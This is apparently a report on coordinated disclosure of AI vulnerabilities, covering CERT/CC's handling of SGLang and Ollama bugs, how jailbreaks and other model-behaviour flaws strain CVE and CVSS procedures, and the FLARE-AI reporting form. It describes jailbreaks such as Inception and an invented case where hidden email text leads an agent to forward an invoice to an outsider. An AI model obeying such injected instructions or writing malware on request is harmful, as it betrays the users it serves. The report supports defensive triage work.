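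If they are the same, Ollama had released a patch eight weeks before CERT/CC told the public that there was none. Ollama answered Cyera with a proposed fix on 25 February, about two weeks after CERT/CC had first tried to make contact, and NewMaxx dates the release of 0.17.1 to the same day. CERT/CC had little chance of noticing, because Ollama's release notes did not mention that the update fixed a security flaw. CERT/CC has not revised its text. The Linux distribution Fedora opened a tracking entry for CVE-2026-5757 in July, and that entry, *CVE-2026-5757 ollama* (Sharma, 2026), still listed no fixed version in mid-August.

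### When maintainers do not answer

A coordinator can classify all these bugs quickly because each is in an identifiable piece of code, and nobody argued that leaking a server's memory or running an attacker's commands was intended behaviour. The cases went wrong because CERT/CC could not get an answer.

The developers' silence did not mean that they had abandoned the software. Orca's timeline of the first SGLang case shows that CERT/CC tried repeatedly to get a response, but nobody replied. Orca reported the flaws on 4 February, through GitHub, which hosts SGLang's code, and to CERT/CC. CERT/CC invited the maintainers to the case on 9 February, wrote to them directly on 17 February, and by 23 February was planning to ask CISA for help. In early March, CERT/CC researcher Christopher Cullen wrote a patch. One part stopped the vulnerable component from listening to the outside network, which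 by itself would have blocked remote attacks. The other part used msgpack but fell back to pickle if that failed, so an attacker on the same machine could still have exploited the code.

CERT/CC published on 12 March, a day after Orca's article and two weeks before the date it had set. On 19 March zwang86 submitted the proposed fix, citing CERT/CC's case number, and several maintainers reviewed it within days. One thought the flaws were less severe than their scores implied, because operators usually keep inference servers on private networks. After the project merged the fix, CERT/CC's coordinator joined the discussion and asked whether someone could represent SGLang on VINCE in future. The May and July notes still list no response.

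Publishing without a patch therefore seems to have led to fixes where private messages had not. Developers proposed a repair a week after the March note and merged the template fix nine days after the April one. The timing doesn't prove that the notes caused the fixes, though zwang86 had clearly seen the March note. Publicity also doesn't always work, since the flaw from May apparently remains unfixed.

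Publication also informs attackers, and Beck's working exploit for the template bug is public. But secrecy protects users only while nobody else finds the flaw. Antiproof independently found one of Orca's pickle bugs and reported it to SGLang on 10 March, five weeks after Orca reported it. Attackers could presumably have found it too. CERT/CC's default of publishing after 45 days looks sensible when a maintainer doesn't respond and the bug is this easy to find. CERT/CC published the May note 46 days after notifying SGLang.

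National CSIRTs face the same problem. Bartłomiej Dmitruk of the security firm Striga found two flaws in the program that updates Ollama on Windows. The updater doesn't check that an update is genuine, and a second flaw lets an attacker who controls the update server's replies add a program to the folder of programs that Windows runs at login. CERT Polska (2026), which coordinated the disclosure, notified the maintainers early but got no details from them about the flaws or the affected versions. It published the flaws on 29 April, about three months after Striga's first report.

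When there is no patch, the most useful part of an advisory is a mitigation that users can apply themselves. For SGLang's network flaws, CERT/CC advised operators to keep the service off untrusted networks, turn off unused endpoints and disable pickle. For the template bug, it advised replacing a function in SGLang's source code, which was less helpful because that requires a developer. Wiz adds that operators should load only trusted model files and restrict access to the reranking endpoint.

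Mitigations can have drawbacks. For Ollama's updater, The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) relays advice to turn off automatic updates and remove Ollama from the Windows startup folder. A user who does this must then remember to install security fixes by hand, including the one for the memory leak Cyera reported.

The coordinator can also assign the CVE ID itself, which spares finders a long wait. When Cyera asked Ollama about an ID, Ollama told it to apply on its own. Cyera applied to MITRE on 2 March and still had no ID on 26 April, when it turned to Echo, a company that is also a CNA. Echo assigned one two days later. For Brown's flaw, CERT/CC reserved CVE-2026-5757 itself on 7 April, but it did not publish the CVE record until 26 June, more than two months after its own note. Anyone who relied on the CVE list would have missed the flaw until then.

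An ID is also less useful if nobody knows which versions it covers, and if the vendor doesn't respond, the coordinator has to work that out. CERT Polska tested Ollama for Windows from 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 and warned that other versions might be vulnerable too. Dmitruk gives the range as 0.12.10 to 0.22.0. CERT/CC's record for Brown's flaw lists a single version of Ollama, and its record for the SGLang template bug lists only "8f3097e", a label for one snapshot of the source code. A company that checks its servers for known flaws by version number could easily miss both.

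## Where model-behaviour flaws stop fitting the procedure

The SGLang and Ollama bugs fit CERT/CC's procedure because each was in an identifiable version of a particular piece of code, and a change to that code would remove it. The stages of coordination depend on these conditions, and a report about a model's behaviour may meet none of them.

Before chatbots were common, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), from CERT/CC and its parent institute, considered what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE IDs. Their paper, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, traced the effects through six areas of a CSIRT's work: discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response. They saw no difficulty with coding mistakes in machine-learning libraries, which CSIRTs already handled. They ran the thought experiment separately for the two hard cases, flaws in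 algorithms and flaws in trained models.

For the algorithm, they used VU#425163, a 2020 CERT/CC note warning that attackers can make a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) give wrong answers if it was trained by gradient descent, the standard method. For the trained model, they used a T-shirt whose printed pattern hides the wearer from Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, two popular programs for detecting people in images. They nicknamed its imaginary entry "CVE-tee".

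Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), list four ways in which machine-learning vulnerabilities tend to differ from traditional ones:

- Patches are harder to make and often incomplete.
- Many systems are inherently vulnerable, because the vendor cannot or will not fix them.
- A flaw may affect only one user's customised model.
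- Demonstration attacks are less useful in practice.

They add that there are exceptions to each. The points about patching have aged better than the other two.

### Intake and validation

Spring and colleagues expected vulnerability discovery to change little, except that many more people would count as finders. One tracker already listed over 1,900 papers on attacks against machine learning published since 2014.

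Intake doesn't need to change much either. The same web form can accept reports of jailbreaks and memory leaks, but the person who reads a jailbreak report needs different knowledge. Spring and colleagues suggested a specialised CSIRT for open-source machine learning, similar to those for industrial control systems.

In 2023 Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute set up an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), which serves defence and national security organisations. It is structured like an ordinary CSIRT, but adds machine-learning specialists to the usual network engineers and system administrators. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports what Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill learned in roughly its first six months. They concluded that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities" and that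 existing security processes were mature enough to adapt. But they found that the complexity of AI systems made triage harder and that tools for identifying vulnerabilities were not ready.

The AISIRT's definition of a vulnerability includes both traditional software bugs and weaknesses in machine learning, and the pair mentioned GPU memory leaks among the threats. Their first lesson is clearly true of those leaks, but less obviously true of a jailbreak.

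Validation is harder because the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a jailbreak works one time in ten. A coordinator who tries it five times has a 59% chance of never seeing it work (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If the vendor's fix has no effect, there is still a 12% chance that the jailbreak will fail twenty times in a row (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). A useful report therefore gives the number of attempts and successes. The security policy may itself be a rate, such as the share of false alarms an operator will accept, and Spring and colleagues warn that analysts can find such policies hard to reason about. Some conventional bugs are intermittent too, for example when they depend on the timing of two processes, but an analyst can usually find the cause in the code.

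Disputes over whether a behaviour is a flaw also arise with AI infrastructure. Keras, a library for building neural networks, could run Python code stored inside a model file. According to *Hacking the AI*, a personal newsletter by afteractionintel, the project treated this as intended for years before the behaviour was assigned CVE-2024-3660 and a severity score of 9.8. Keras at least had an obvious remedy, a "safe mode" meant to block such code by default.

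### Severity

A coordinator ranks reports partly by severity, and under CVSS, scorers should consider a flaw's "reasonable worst case". That case is hard to determine for an algorithm that might be used to sort holiday photographs or steer a car.

Spring and colleagues tried to score VU#425163 anyway. An attacker could exploit it automatically over a network, without logging in or needing any action by a user. The attack could also change the behaviour of the car or robot that contains the model, so its effects spread beyond the vulnerable component. They rated the harm to integrity as high because the model gives wrong answers, and the harm to availability as high because, in the worst case, a Tesla might change lanes and crash. Even with no harm to confidentiality, the score was 10.0, the maximum.

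A jailbreak's CVSS score can vary widely depending on how the scorer interprets the metrics. CVSS gives 0 to a flaw that doesn't harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, however easy it is to exploit. But if the scorer counts a forbidden answer as slight harm to integrity, confined to the chatbot, a jailbreak that is easy to exploit gets 5.3.

Spring and colleagues doubted that 10.0 was a reasonable score and suspected that CVSS was at fault. People who work with industrial control systems, medical devices and robots also complain that CVSS doesn't suit their products. The problem could be worse for trained models, because worst-case reasoning would score most of them above 9.0 and fill the queue with "critical" reports. Spring and colleagues prefer a scheme that sets priorities separately for each kind of stakeholder. A coordinator can also rank a case in words, as CERT/CC did for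 the Inception jailbreak.

### Affected versions

Advisories normally list affected versions, but no public list shows which products use which learning algorithms. Spring and colleagues expected some vendors to refuse to supply one, saying their choice of algorithm was a trade secret.

A trained model is easier to identify, since it is a file with a version and may stay in use for years. But developers copy and adapt it. Faster R-CNN began as a MATLAB program, its makers later released a Python version, and others rebuilt it in several machine-learning libraries. Someone would have to decide which of these count as the same vulnerable model and find them all.

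Lohn and Hoffman also note that a phone's face-recognition system adapts to its owner, so an image that fools one phone may not fool another of the same make. Security teams can normally check that everyone has the same patched software by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. Customised models have different hashes, and a matching version number is little help in telling whether two users share a flaw.

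This matters much more for open models that companies download and retrain than for a hosted chatbot, where many customers use the same weights. But the vendor of a hosted chatbot can change a filter or a standing instruction without releasing a new version. Gilbert + Tobin's *Why your current cybersecurity policies won't cover you* notes that where developers retrain a model continuously, its vulnerabilities may be "highly ephemeral", and that it becomes hard to work out what went wrong and when. A coordinator may have to record the date of the test instead of a version.

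Records of conventional software bugs can also be incomplete. CERT/CC's entry for the SGLang template bug named only one snapshot of the source code. However, anyone with enough time could have tested earlier and later releases to find out which were affected. Nobody outside the vendor can do that for a hosted chatbot once the vendor has replaced it.

### One weakness, many vendors

Coordinators are used to cases with many vendors. LeftoverLocals involved most of the GPU industry, but each GPU maker could run the same test and write its own fix. Bugs in shared software are often even simpler to handle, because the project that maintains it can fix the code and pass the new version to everyone downstream.

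The Inception jailbreak worked on eight services, but the cause was not a shared library, so there was no upstream maintainer who could fix it for all of them.

The closest conventional parallel is a flaw in a communications protocol. Products that implement Bluetooth inherit its flaws even if they share no code. Under the CVE rules in force in 2020, a flawed specification received one ID if nobody could implement it securely. If a secure implementation was possible, each insecure product received its own ID. Spring and colleagues applied these rules to VU#425163, found no known secure way to train a model by gradient descent, and concluded that the rules called for a single ID.

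Several of the authors and their colleagues at CERT/CC were nevertheless uneasy. They thought the problem might belong in CWE as a type of weakness, for three reasons:

- Nobody owns gradient descent, whereas a standards body usually looks after a protocol.
- Attackers cannot reach every trained model, so use of the algorithm does not prove that a system is exploitable.
- Many organisations require staff to fix anything with a CVE ID promptly, and there was no complete fix to apply.

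The paper leaves the disagreement unresolved. The ownership objection is much weaker for today's chatbots, since each has a developer that can change it, but the objection about fixes still applies.

Even a coordinator with the right list of vendors might struggle to explain why it was contacting them. Spring and colleagues expected machine-learning researchers to be confused by a CVE ID for a weakness that had been public for years. They also worried that researchers would see an ID as a black mark and stop sharing their models.

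Some of this is inexperience, which CERT/CC also sees in makers of connected devices. CERT/CC compares new vendors' reactions to the stages of grief, from denial to acceptance. Medical device makers went through a similar adjustment, with help from regulators and an industry group for sharing security information. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* (2026), McIlvenny urges AI researchers to join the security field, learn what they can and change what needs changing.

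Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that model developers should tell each other about significant risks and any mitigations they find. For Inception, this would work better than separate conversations with eight developers. A coordinator could run the exchange much like any other case with several vendors, though the developers might end up with eight partial defences and no common fix.

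### Repair

Security staff distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which only reduces the harm. Few flaws in model behaviour have a fix short of retiring the system. Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020 that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew how its developers had defended it. If each model had a CVE ID, the IDs would stay open indefinitely.

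Lohn and Hoffman give an example of a partial defence that made a model less accurate. Changes to an image that are too subtle for a person to notice can fool an image classifier. The winning entry in a competition to fix this trained on over a billion extra images. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and the attacks still worked more than half the time. Defences can also work against each other. For example, one that stops an attacker from hiding a tank in an image may make it easier to make a tank appear where there is none.

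A repair can be too expensive even when developers know how to make it. OpenAI noticed a bug in its GPT-3 language model that it could have addressed by correcting the training data and retraining the model, but decided that the bug did not justify the estimated $4.6 million cost.

But vendors do handle some model-behaviour flaws in the conventional way. Apple addressed CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Face ID, by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple released no details, so Spring and colleagues had to base their thought experiment on a T-shirt instead. The case shows that a vendor can assign an ID to a flaw in a model and ship an improved model, but not how completely the new model fixed the flaw.

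Conventional flaws can also be hard to fix. Spectre and Meltdown were in processors, so fixes came slowly and reduced performance. Old Windows XP systems left Britain's National Health Service exposed to the WannaCry attack in 2017 because no patch was available for them. CERT/CC adds that many connected devices are difficult or impossible to update.

Connected devices and hosted chatbots are often hard to fix for different reasons. The maker of a connected device may know exactly which line of code to change but have no way to deliver the change, whereas the operator of a hosted chatbot can update it for all customers quickly but may not know which update would remove the flaw. Hardware makers can also correct a fault in the next design, as Apple did for LeftoverLocals, but a new model may resist the reported jailbreak and still be vulnerable to a slightly different one.

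This makes it hard for coordinators to know when to close a case. They can ask the vendor what it changed and how often the attack still succeeds, which is more informative than a status of "fixed".

### When to publish

If no complete fix is coming, a delay before publication achieves less, and no obvious event brings it to an end.

CERT/CC warns that announcing a problem without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until one is available. A jailbreak prompt is the whole exploit, so once it is published, attackers only need to copy it.

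Lohn and Hoffman nevertheless favour more disclosure, to users as well as vendors. If the vendor can't remove a flaw, users need to know what risk they are accepting, and other researchers can work on mitigations. They contrast this with British government policy, which is not to disclose vulnerabilities in "vulnerable-by-design" software because fixing one flaw would not make it secure. The same reasoning, applied to machine learning, could keep users from hearing about many flaws.

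They also want disclosures to include working attacks, so that security teams can test their own customised models. They thought this fairly safe in 2022 because attacks on machine learning were unreliable. A pattern painted on a missile launcher, for instance, might fail if one camera frame caught it from the wrong angle.

That reassurance does not apply to chatbots, because a jailbreak requires no physical materials such as paint and the attacker loses little if several attempts fail. *Mind the Gap* (2024) also cites attacks on systems already in use, including bypassed malware detectors and search-engine poisoning. It would be safer to give the working prompt only to vendors and trusted testers, and to describe only the technique in public.

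Finders may not wait for a coordinator to decide. Spring and colleagues observe that researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to publish without warning anyone, and are under pressure to publish quickly. Spring and colleagues predicted that this would conflict with the security community's habit of notifying vendors first, but did not predict how the conflict would end. They found one example of restraint, OpenAI's staged release of its GPT-2 language model over six months.

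Secrecy is also in question for ordinary bugs. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley wrote on a security mailing list that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as easy for others to find, and to stop handling such reports privately. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Jacob, 2026) quotes the thread. His worry is reasonable, because two firms had independently found the same SGLang bug within weeks.

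CERT/CC's existing policy works reasonably well for model-behaviour flaws because its 45-day disclosure deadline does not depend on a patch. The vendor can use that time to add filters or restrict the model's access to tools, and the coordinator can then publish without claiming that the flaw is fixed.

### What users can do

After a vulnerability is published, an organisation has to find its affected systems and protect them. Scanning software finds many of them. For example, a scanner that detects version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server can look up that version and report that the server is vulnerable to CVE-2017-9788 and needs an update.

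Spring and colleagues doubted that any simple scan could find flaws in learning algorithms, and expected staff to annotate their inventories largely by hand. In one outcome they imagined, CVE IDs would exist for these flaws but have no practical effect, because nobody would match them to real systems. In another, organisations would know exactly which systems were vulnerable but have no fix to install. They called this slightly overdramatic, since an owner can still limit a system's access or decide that the system is not worth the risk.

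If a model-behaviour flaw received a CVE ID, US federal agencies could be obliged to patch it even when no patch exists. Agencies usually take an instruction to patch all "known" vulnerabilities to mean those in the National Vulnerability Database, which requires a CVE ID for every entry.

Advice is more useful when it concerns a particular model and attack. For CVE-tee, Spring and colleagues suggest requiring people on the site to wear a uniform or using infrared cameras, since a pattern of heat is harder to make than a printed T-shirt. A general note on gradient descent could only include advice to monitor inputs and add other safeguards.

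Lohn and Hoffman expect responsibility to shift from vendors to users and their security teams. This is plausible for a company that runs its own model, but someone who uses a hosted chatbot can't retrain it or change its filters, and can do little beyond limiting the data and tools it receives. The vendor therefore keeps more of the responsibility than Lohn and Hoffman predicted.

Other technologies share part of the detection problem. CERT/CC says that vulnerability databases cover traditional computers better than mobile, web and connected devices. Better records would help a scanner with most of those products, but even a perfect record of a jailbreak would not give the scanner a reliable version number to look for.

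### Fit by stage

The mismatch is worst where the procedure needs a list of versions or a complete patch.

| Stage | Fit for model-behaviour flaws | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report intake | Fits | The same form and tracking system work, though staff need machine-learning expertise |
| Validation | Fits with changes | Staff must repeat the test and record how often the attack succeeds |
| Severity ranking | Fits with changes | CVSS can give extreme scores, so coordinators need to judge the harm in context |
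| Identifying affected versions | Does not fit | Hosted models change without notice, and retrained copies may behave differently |
| Contacting vendors | Fits with changes | Coordinators can handle many vendors, but no single supplier can repair independently trained models |
| Repair | Does not fit | Most changes make the behaviour rarer without ruling it out |
| Publication | Fits with changes | A deadline still works, but it allows time for mitigation and not for a complete patch |
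| Detection and patching by users | Does not fit | Scanners have no reliable version to match, and users often have nothing to install |

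## Classifying an incoming report

CERT/CC staff have to work out whether each report describes a conventional software bug or a flaw in model behaviour, because reports arrive without that label. They do this before looking for affected versions or asking anyone for a patch.

The intake form provides only some of the facts analysts need. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* has fields for the product's name, the version tested, a technical description, the conditions an attacker needs, and the tools the finder used. A reporter who doesn't know the version can enter "unknown", which suits hosted chatbots. One submission can also describe several vulnerabilities in the same product, so an analyst may have to split it.

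CERT/CC's method for choosing cases doesn't depend on the kind of flaw either. In CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination*, the analyst can decline a report, track it without acting, or coordinate it. The choice depends on seven things:

- whether the report is already public
- whether the finder has contacted a supplier
- whether the report is credible
- whether there is one supplier or several
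- whether the suppliers are responding
- how useful the exploit is to an attacker
- how far it threatens public safety

CERT/CC declines a report if it is public or nobody has contacted a supplier, unless the flaw involves several suppliers, is extremely useful to attackers and significantly threatens public safety.

An analyst can therefore accept a case before knowing whether the fault is in the code or the weights. The distinction matters later, when the analyst decides whom to contact and what to ask them for.

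### FLARE-AI

Some researchers want sorting to start while the reporter is still filling in the form. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, argued that many people who find AI flaws either never report them or tell only one of the affected developers. They proposed a standard report and a central body to pass it on. FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), an open-source website launched on 1 July 2026, grew out of that proposal. A reporter fills in one form and can send the resulting report to several organisations.

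To design it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies, incident databases and others. They looked at most of the forms in mid-2025, so some details may have changed. The systems most relevant to a coordinator differ widely:

| System | Accepts | Categories used | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | None | 13 | 23–29 |
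| CISA | Security incidents | Impacts | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | Impacts, harms | 15 | 53 |
| Anthropic's security form | Vulnerabilities | Flaws, attackers' tactics | 5 | 9–20 |
| OpenAI's security form | Vulnerabilities | Flaws | 4 | 7 |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents | Harms | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| FLARE-AI | Hazards, vulnerabilities, all incidents | Flaws, harms, tactics, impacts | 6 | 17–30 |

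Three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, and eight have some process for sharing reports with other organisations. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms record whether the flaw is already public, although coordinators say they need this to set priorities. Most forms identify the model only by name. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

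Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including two people from CERT/CC and one each from CISA and MITRE. Some of the security researchers among them tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found before. Reporters wanted a short form and recipients wanted detail, so the final form has few required fields and shows others only when relevant.

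One objection from academic researchers, particularly important for triage, concerns the form's section on the factors responsible for a flaw, such as training data or the system prompt. A reporter outside the company can describe the behaviour much more reliably than its cause, which they often can't know, especially if the model is closed.

FLARE-AI's four main terms are:

- A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows somebody to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system.
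- A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers commonly use this word.
- A vulnerability is also a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but security professionals commonly use this word for threats to software.
- An incident is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation.

The definition of a flaw is close to CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, but covers more than security policies. The definitions of "hazard" and "vulnerability" differ only in who uses each word and for what purpose. Those two definitions would not help an analyst tell a bug in a server from a behaviour learned in training.

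The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes to the third, the website blocks the normal submission and gives directions to the appropriate authorities, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which of four types of report the website creates: a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. Presumably a flaw that an attacker could use but that has not yet caused harm becomes a vulnerability report.

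That type would include both a GPU memory leak and a jailbreak. Later fields give better clues to the layer, including categories of flaw based on lists from OWASP, a software security non-profit. For reports that might receive CVE IDs, Longpre and colleagues group prompt injection with "traditional security vulnerabilities", a grouping that some in the field would dispute.

### Who does the sorting, and when

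CERT/CC's own form has 13 required fields but doesn't ask the reporter to choose from a list of flaw types, and staff classify the flaw afterwards. FLARE-AI uses the reporter's answers to assign a provisional type and suggest a list of recipients before anyone at a coordinator reads the report.

The shorter form may encourage more people to report, but it can leave the analyst with more to find out. FLARE-AI's six core fields cover the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the impact and the time. Steps for reproducing the flaw and statistics on how often it occurs are optional. A jailbreak report could therefore arrive without a success rate, and the analyst would have to ask for it or measure it.

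One place a report can go is VINCE, CERT/CC's case platform. Staff from CERT/CC and the Software Engineering Institute's AISIRT review it there and arrange disclosure if they think the report warrants it. The reporter's answers influence where the report goes, but people at CERT/CC still decide what it describes and whether to act on it.

However, a report sent to VINCE may no longer reach CISA's caseworkers, because CISA has been moving its own cases to a separate platform, VINCE-NT. All reports to CISA must go there after 17 November 2026. A reporter who wants CISA to act should check that FLARE-AI has sent the report to the right platform.

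There is little evidence of how much people use FLARE-AI. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described it at launch as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. No later usage figures appear to be public. Its designers have left its effect on reporting rates and triage times for future research, so it is too early to say that it speeds up triage.

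### Five questions for the analyst

The analyst cannot tell from either form which layer is at fault, but can work through the questions below in order. These questions combine CERT/CC's definitions and triage method, FLARE-AI, and the cases described earlier, and are not an official procedure.

1. Whose security policy does the behaviour violate?
2. Which component would have to change?
3. Can the analyst name the affected versions?
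4. Do other vendors' products share the flaw?
5. Has harm already occurred?

The analyst should first identify the violated policy, because without one there is no vulnerability under CERT/CC's definition. If one user can read another's memory, the policy belongs to whoever runs the computer, and the ordinary procedure applies. If a chatbot writes malware, the policy usually belongs to the model's developer. The analyst should then find the relevant rule and cite it when contacting the company, which may otherwise reply that the model is working normally. If a chatbot gets a date wrong, it probably hasn't violated any security policy, and the analyst can decline the report and suggest that the reporter contact the vendor's support desk.

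Whom the analyst contacts first depends on what has to change. If it is code or hardware, the analyst contacts its maintainer and asks for a fix. If the only remedies are retraining, filters or tighter limits on what the model may do, the analyst contacts the developer or operator and asks how often the attack works before and after the change.

Testing with an unrelated model can help show whether a flaw lies in the original model or the surrounding software. If the flaw persists, the software is probably at fault. If it disappears, the result is less informative, because the new model may have ignored an instruction that the software should have blocked. If the faulty component is still unclear, the analyst can write to the makers of both the model and the software and leave the classification open.

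Transluce, a non-profit AI evaluator, published a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that counts a problem as a security vulnerability only if it is widely agreed to be undesirable, is likely to help attackers cause near-term harm, and has a specific, feasible technical fix. The policy calls most other problems with a model, such as flattery or deception, "behavioral flaws", and Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing them.

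The requirement for a specific fix resembles the question about components. But Transluce also counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, and these seldom have a specific fix. It seems to include them because they are dangerous, which makes sense for an evaluator deciding whether to give a developer advance notice. A coordinator should assess the danger and the component separately, because it needs the first to decide how quickly to act and the second to identify who can act.

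If the analyst can name the affected versions, the next step is to test the releases on either side and list the full range. For a hosted model, the record should give the model's name, how the tester reached it, the test date and the success rate. An unknown version does not by itself prove that the model is at fault, because the finder may not know which release of a server a company is running.

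When other products share the flaw, the analyst should find out why. If they contain the same code, the analyst can contact the code's upstream maintainer first. If separately trained models respond to the same trick, each developer needs its own notice. Transluce similarly allows itself to warn other developers about a vulnerability that might transfer to their systems. CERT/CC is more likely to accept a report that involves several suppliers.

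Harm comes last because it is weak evidence of the kind of flaw, but an analyst who sees signs of an attack should deal with the attack first. If somebody is already exploiting the flaw, the affected organisation needs incident responders, and the coordinator may have to publish sooner.

Even this yes-or-no question can be hard to answer. FLARE-AI's sample report describes a tester who extracted part of a language model's weights through its public interface. It marks real-world harm as "true" but lists testing as the method of discovery. An analyst could reasonably count the extraction as a harm or as only a demonstration of one. The analyst should record what happened and to whom, as well as the yes or no.

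### Four invented reports

The following reports are invented, but each resembles a kind that coordinators could receive:

- A program on a shared workstation can read pieces of another user's chatbot conversation from GPU memory. This happens with driver version 8.1 but not 8.0.
- A model file runs a hidden command when an operator loads it into version 2.4 of an inference server. One company has loaded the file and lost passwords.
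- A role-playing prompt gets a hosted chatbot to write malware in 7 of 20 attempts. It also works on two other companies' chatbots.
- A user asks an email agent to summarise the inbox. One message contains hidden text telling the agent to forward an invoice to an outside address, and it does so in 12 of 20 tests.

| Question | Driver leak | Malicious model file | Jailbreak | Email agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
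| Whose policy? | The workstation's owner | The server's operator | The model's developer | The mailbox's owner |
| Which component? | The driver | The inference server | The model or its filters | Undecided |
| Affected versions? | 8.1 | 2.4, perhaps others | No, only the date of the test | For the application, but perhaps not for the model |
| Other vendors? | None known | Perhaps, if they load files the same way | Yes, two | Untested |
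| Harm so far? | None known | Yes | None known | None known |

The driver leak and the malicious file are both conventional software bugs, because changing the driver or the server would fix them. As with the SGLang model files, the word "model" in the report does not mean the weights are at fault. The main difference is that the malicious file is more urgent, because the affected company needs to change its passwords while the maintainer works on a fix.

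Unlike these two, the jailbreak has no known component to repair that all three chatbots share. The analyst therefore has to contact three developers, and each may reduce the jailbreak's success rate by a different amount. There is also no version range to publish.

The email agent is harder to classify. Its maker could require the user's approval before any message leaves the company, which would stop the silent leak even if the model still obeyed the hidden text. That suggests the fault is in the application, as would NVIDIA's test for CVE IDs. But the maker might answer that customers bought the agent to send mail without asking, and that the model should recognise a malicious instruction. The analyst can't settle this from the report alone, because the answer depends partly on what the maker promised and whether the agent would still be usable with a restriction. Both the agent's maker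 and the model's developer therefore need to hear about the flaw.

FLARE-AI would probably group the four reports differently. The driver leak, the jailbreak and the email agent would all be vulnerabilities, because an attacker could use them but nobody has yet been harmed. The malicious file would be a security incident. This grouping helps find the urgent case, but it puts the easiest and hardest reports to classify in the same category.

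CERT/CC has different priorities. It might decline the driver leak if the vendor is already working with the finder, because a coordinator would have little to add. It has more reason to take the jailbreak, which involves several suppliers. But if the finder has already posted the prompt on social media, as often happens with jailbreaks, CERT/CC would probably decline it too, because one forbidden answer is unlikely to give an attacker enough to qualify for the exception.

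### Reports that end up in the wrong category

The wording of a report can mislead an analyst. If the driver leak arrived under the title "Chatbot reveals other people's messages", a CSIRT might dismiss it as a chatbot misbehaving, or forward it to a model developer's safety team, which would test the model, find nothing wrong and close the case. LeftoverLocals could have been mishandled this way, since its main demonstration reconstructed a chatbot's answer.

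A quick check is to replace "chatbot" with "spreadsheet" and see whether the complaint still makes sense. If it does, the report probably describes a software bug. For example, a program that can read another user's spreadsheet from GPU memory is clearly a security problem. A complaint that a chatbot agreed to play a villain and write malware makes no sense about a spreadsheet, so it probably describes a flaw in model behaviour.

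The opposite mistake is to treat a jailbreak as code execution. For example, a finder persuades a chatbot to "run" a command, receives a user name and a list of files, and reports that an attacker can take over the server. A language model can write convincing output like this without running anything. Even if the command did run, it may have run in a sandbox that the vendor provides for this purpose.

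The analyst must confirm that the command ran and that it reached something it should not have. On a test installation, the analyst can put a random number in a file outside the sandbox and see whether the chatbot can retrieve it. For a hosted service, the vendor can check its logs. If there is no sign of forbidden access, the finder may still have found a jailbreak but has not shown control of a server.

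Participants in the CVE Program's July forum said they received ordinary bugs presented as vulnerabilities, and findings that ignored whom or what a product was designed to trust. Many reports now look professional even when they are wrong, so good writing is weak evidence that a report is valid. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that AI models can overstate severity when asked only for a score, and suggested having them judge each CVSS attribute against its definition instead. An analyst can assess a supposed code-execution flaw the same way, starting with what access the attacker gained.

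AI tools could help classify reports, but their output needs checking. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University told the forum that models were better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing its exact CWE type. Okeke acknowledged that the NVD labels used as the reference might contain errors. The NVD did file LeftoverLocals under the wrong type, so a mismatch between a model's output and the NVD label is not always the model's error.

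Jessy Ayala's team at the University of California, Irvine is developing a triage tool called MINT that checks, among other things, whether the files and functions named in a report exist. That check could quickly expose an invented software bug. But a jailbreak report usually names neither, so the analyst still has to run the prompt, probably more than once.

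## Who accepts the report and who assigns an identifier

Once an analyst identifies the faulty component, the coordinator needs someone at the responsible company to take the report. Many AI companies don't publish an address for reports. Others accept reports about their software but not about what their models write. A company that accepts a report may still refuse to give the flaw a CVE ID.

### What vendors' policies cover

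The best evidence on what vendors accept comes from a University of Edinburgh study, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from the research firm Gartner's lists of products in nine AI categories. They found 168 policy documents by searching company websites, platforms that host bug bounties (schemes that pay finders for valid reports), and security.txt files, in which websites give their security contacts.

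The other 96 vendors, or 36%, had no disclosure channel, not even an email address. Of all 264 vendors, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% gave only a contact address. Makers of data science and machine-learning platforms most often lacked a channel, at 68%, compared with only 8% of companies that provide models. A report of a conventional software bug in AI infrastructure can therefore lack a recipient too.

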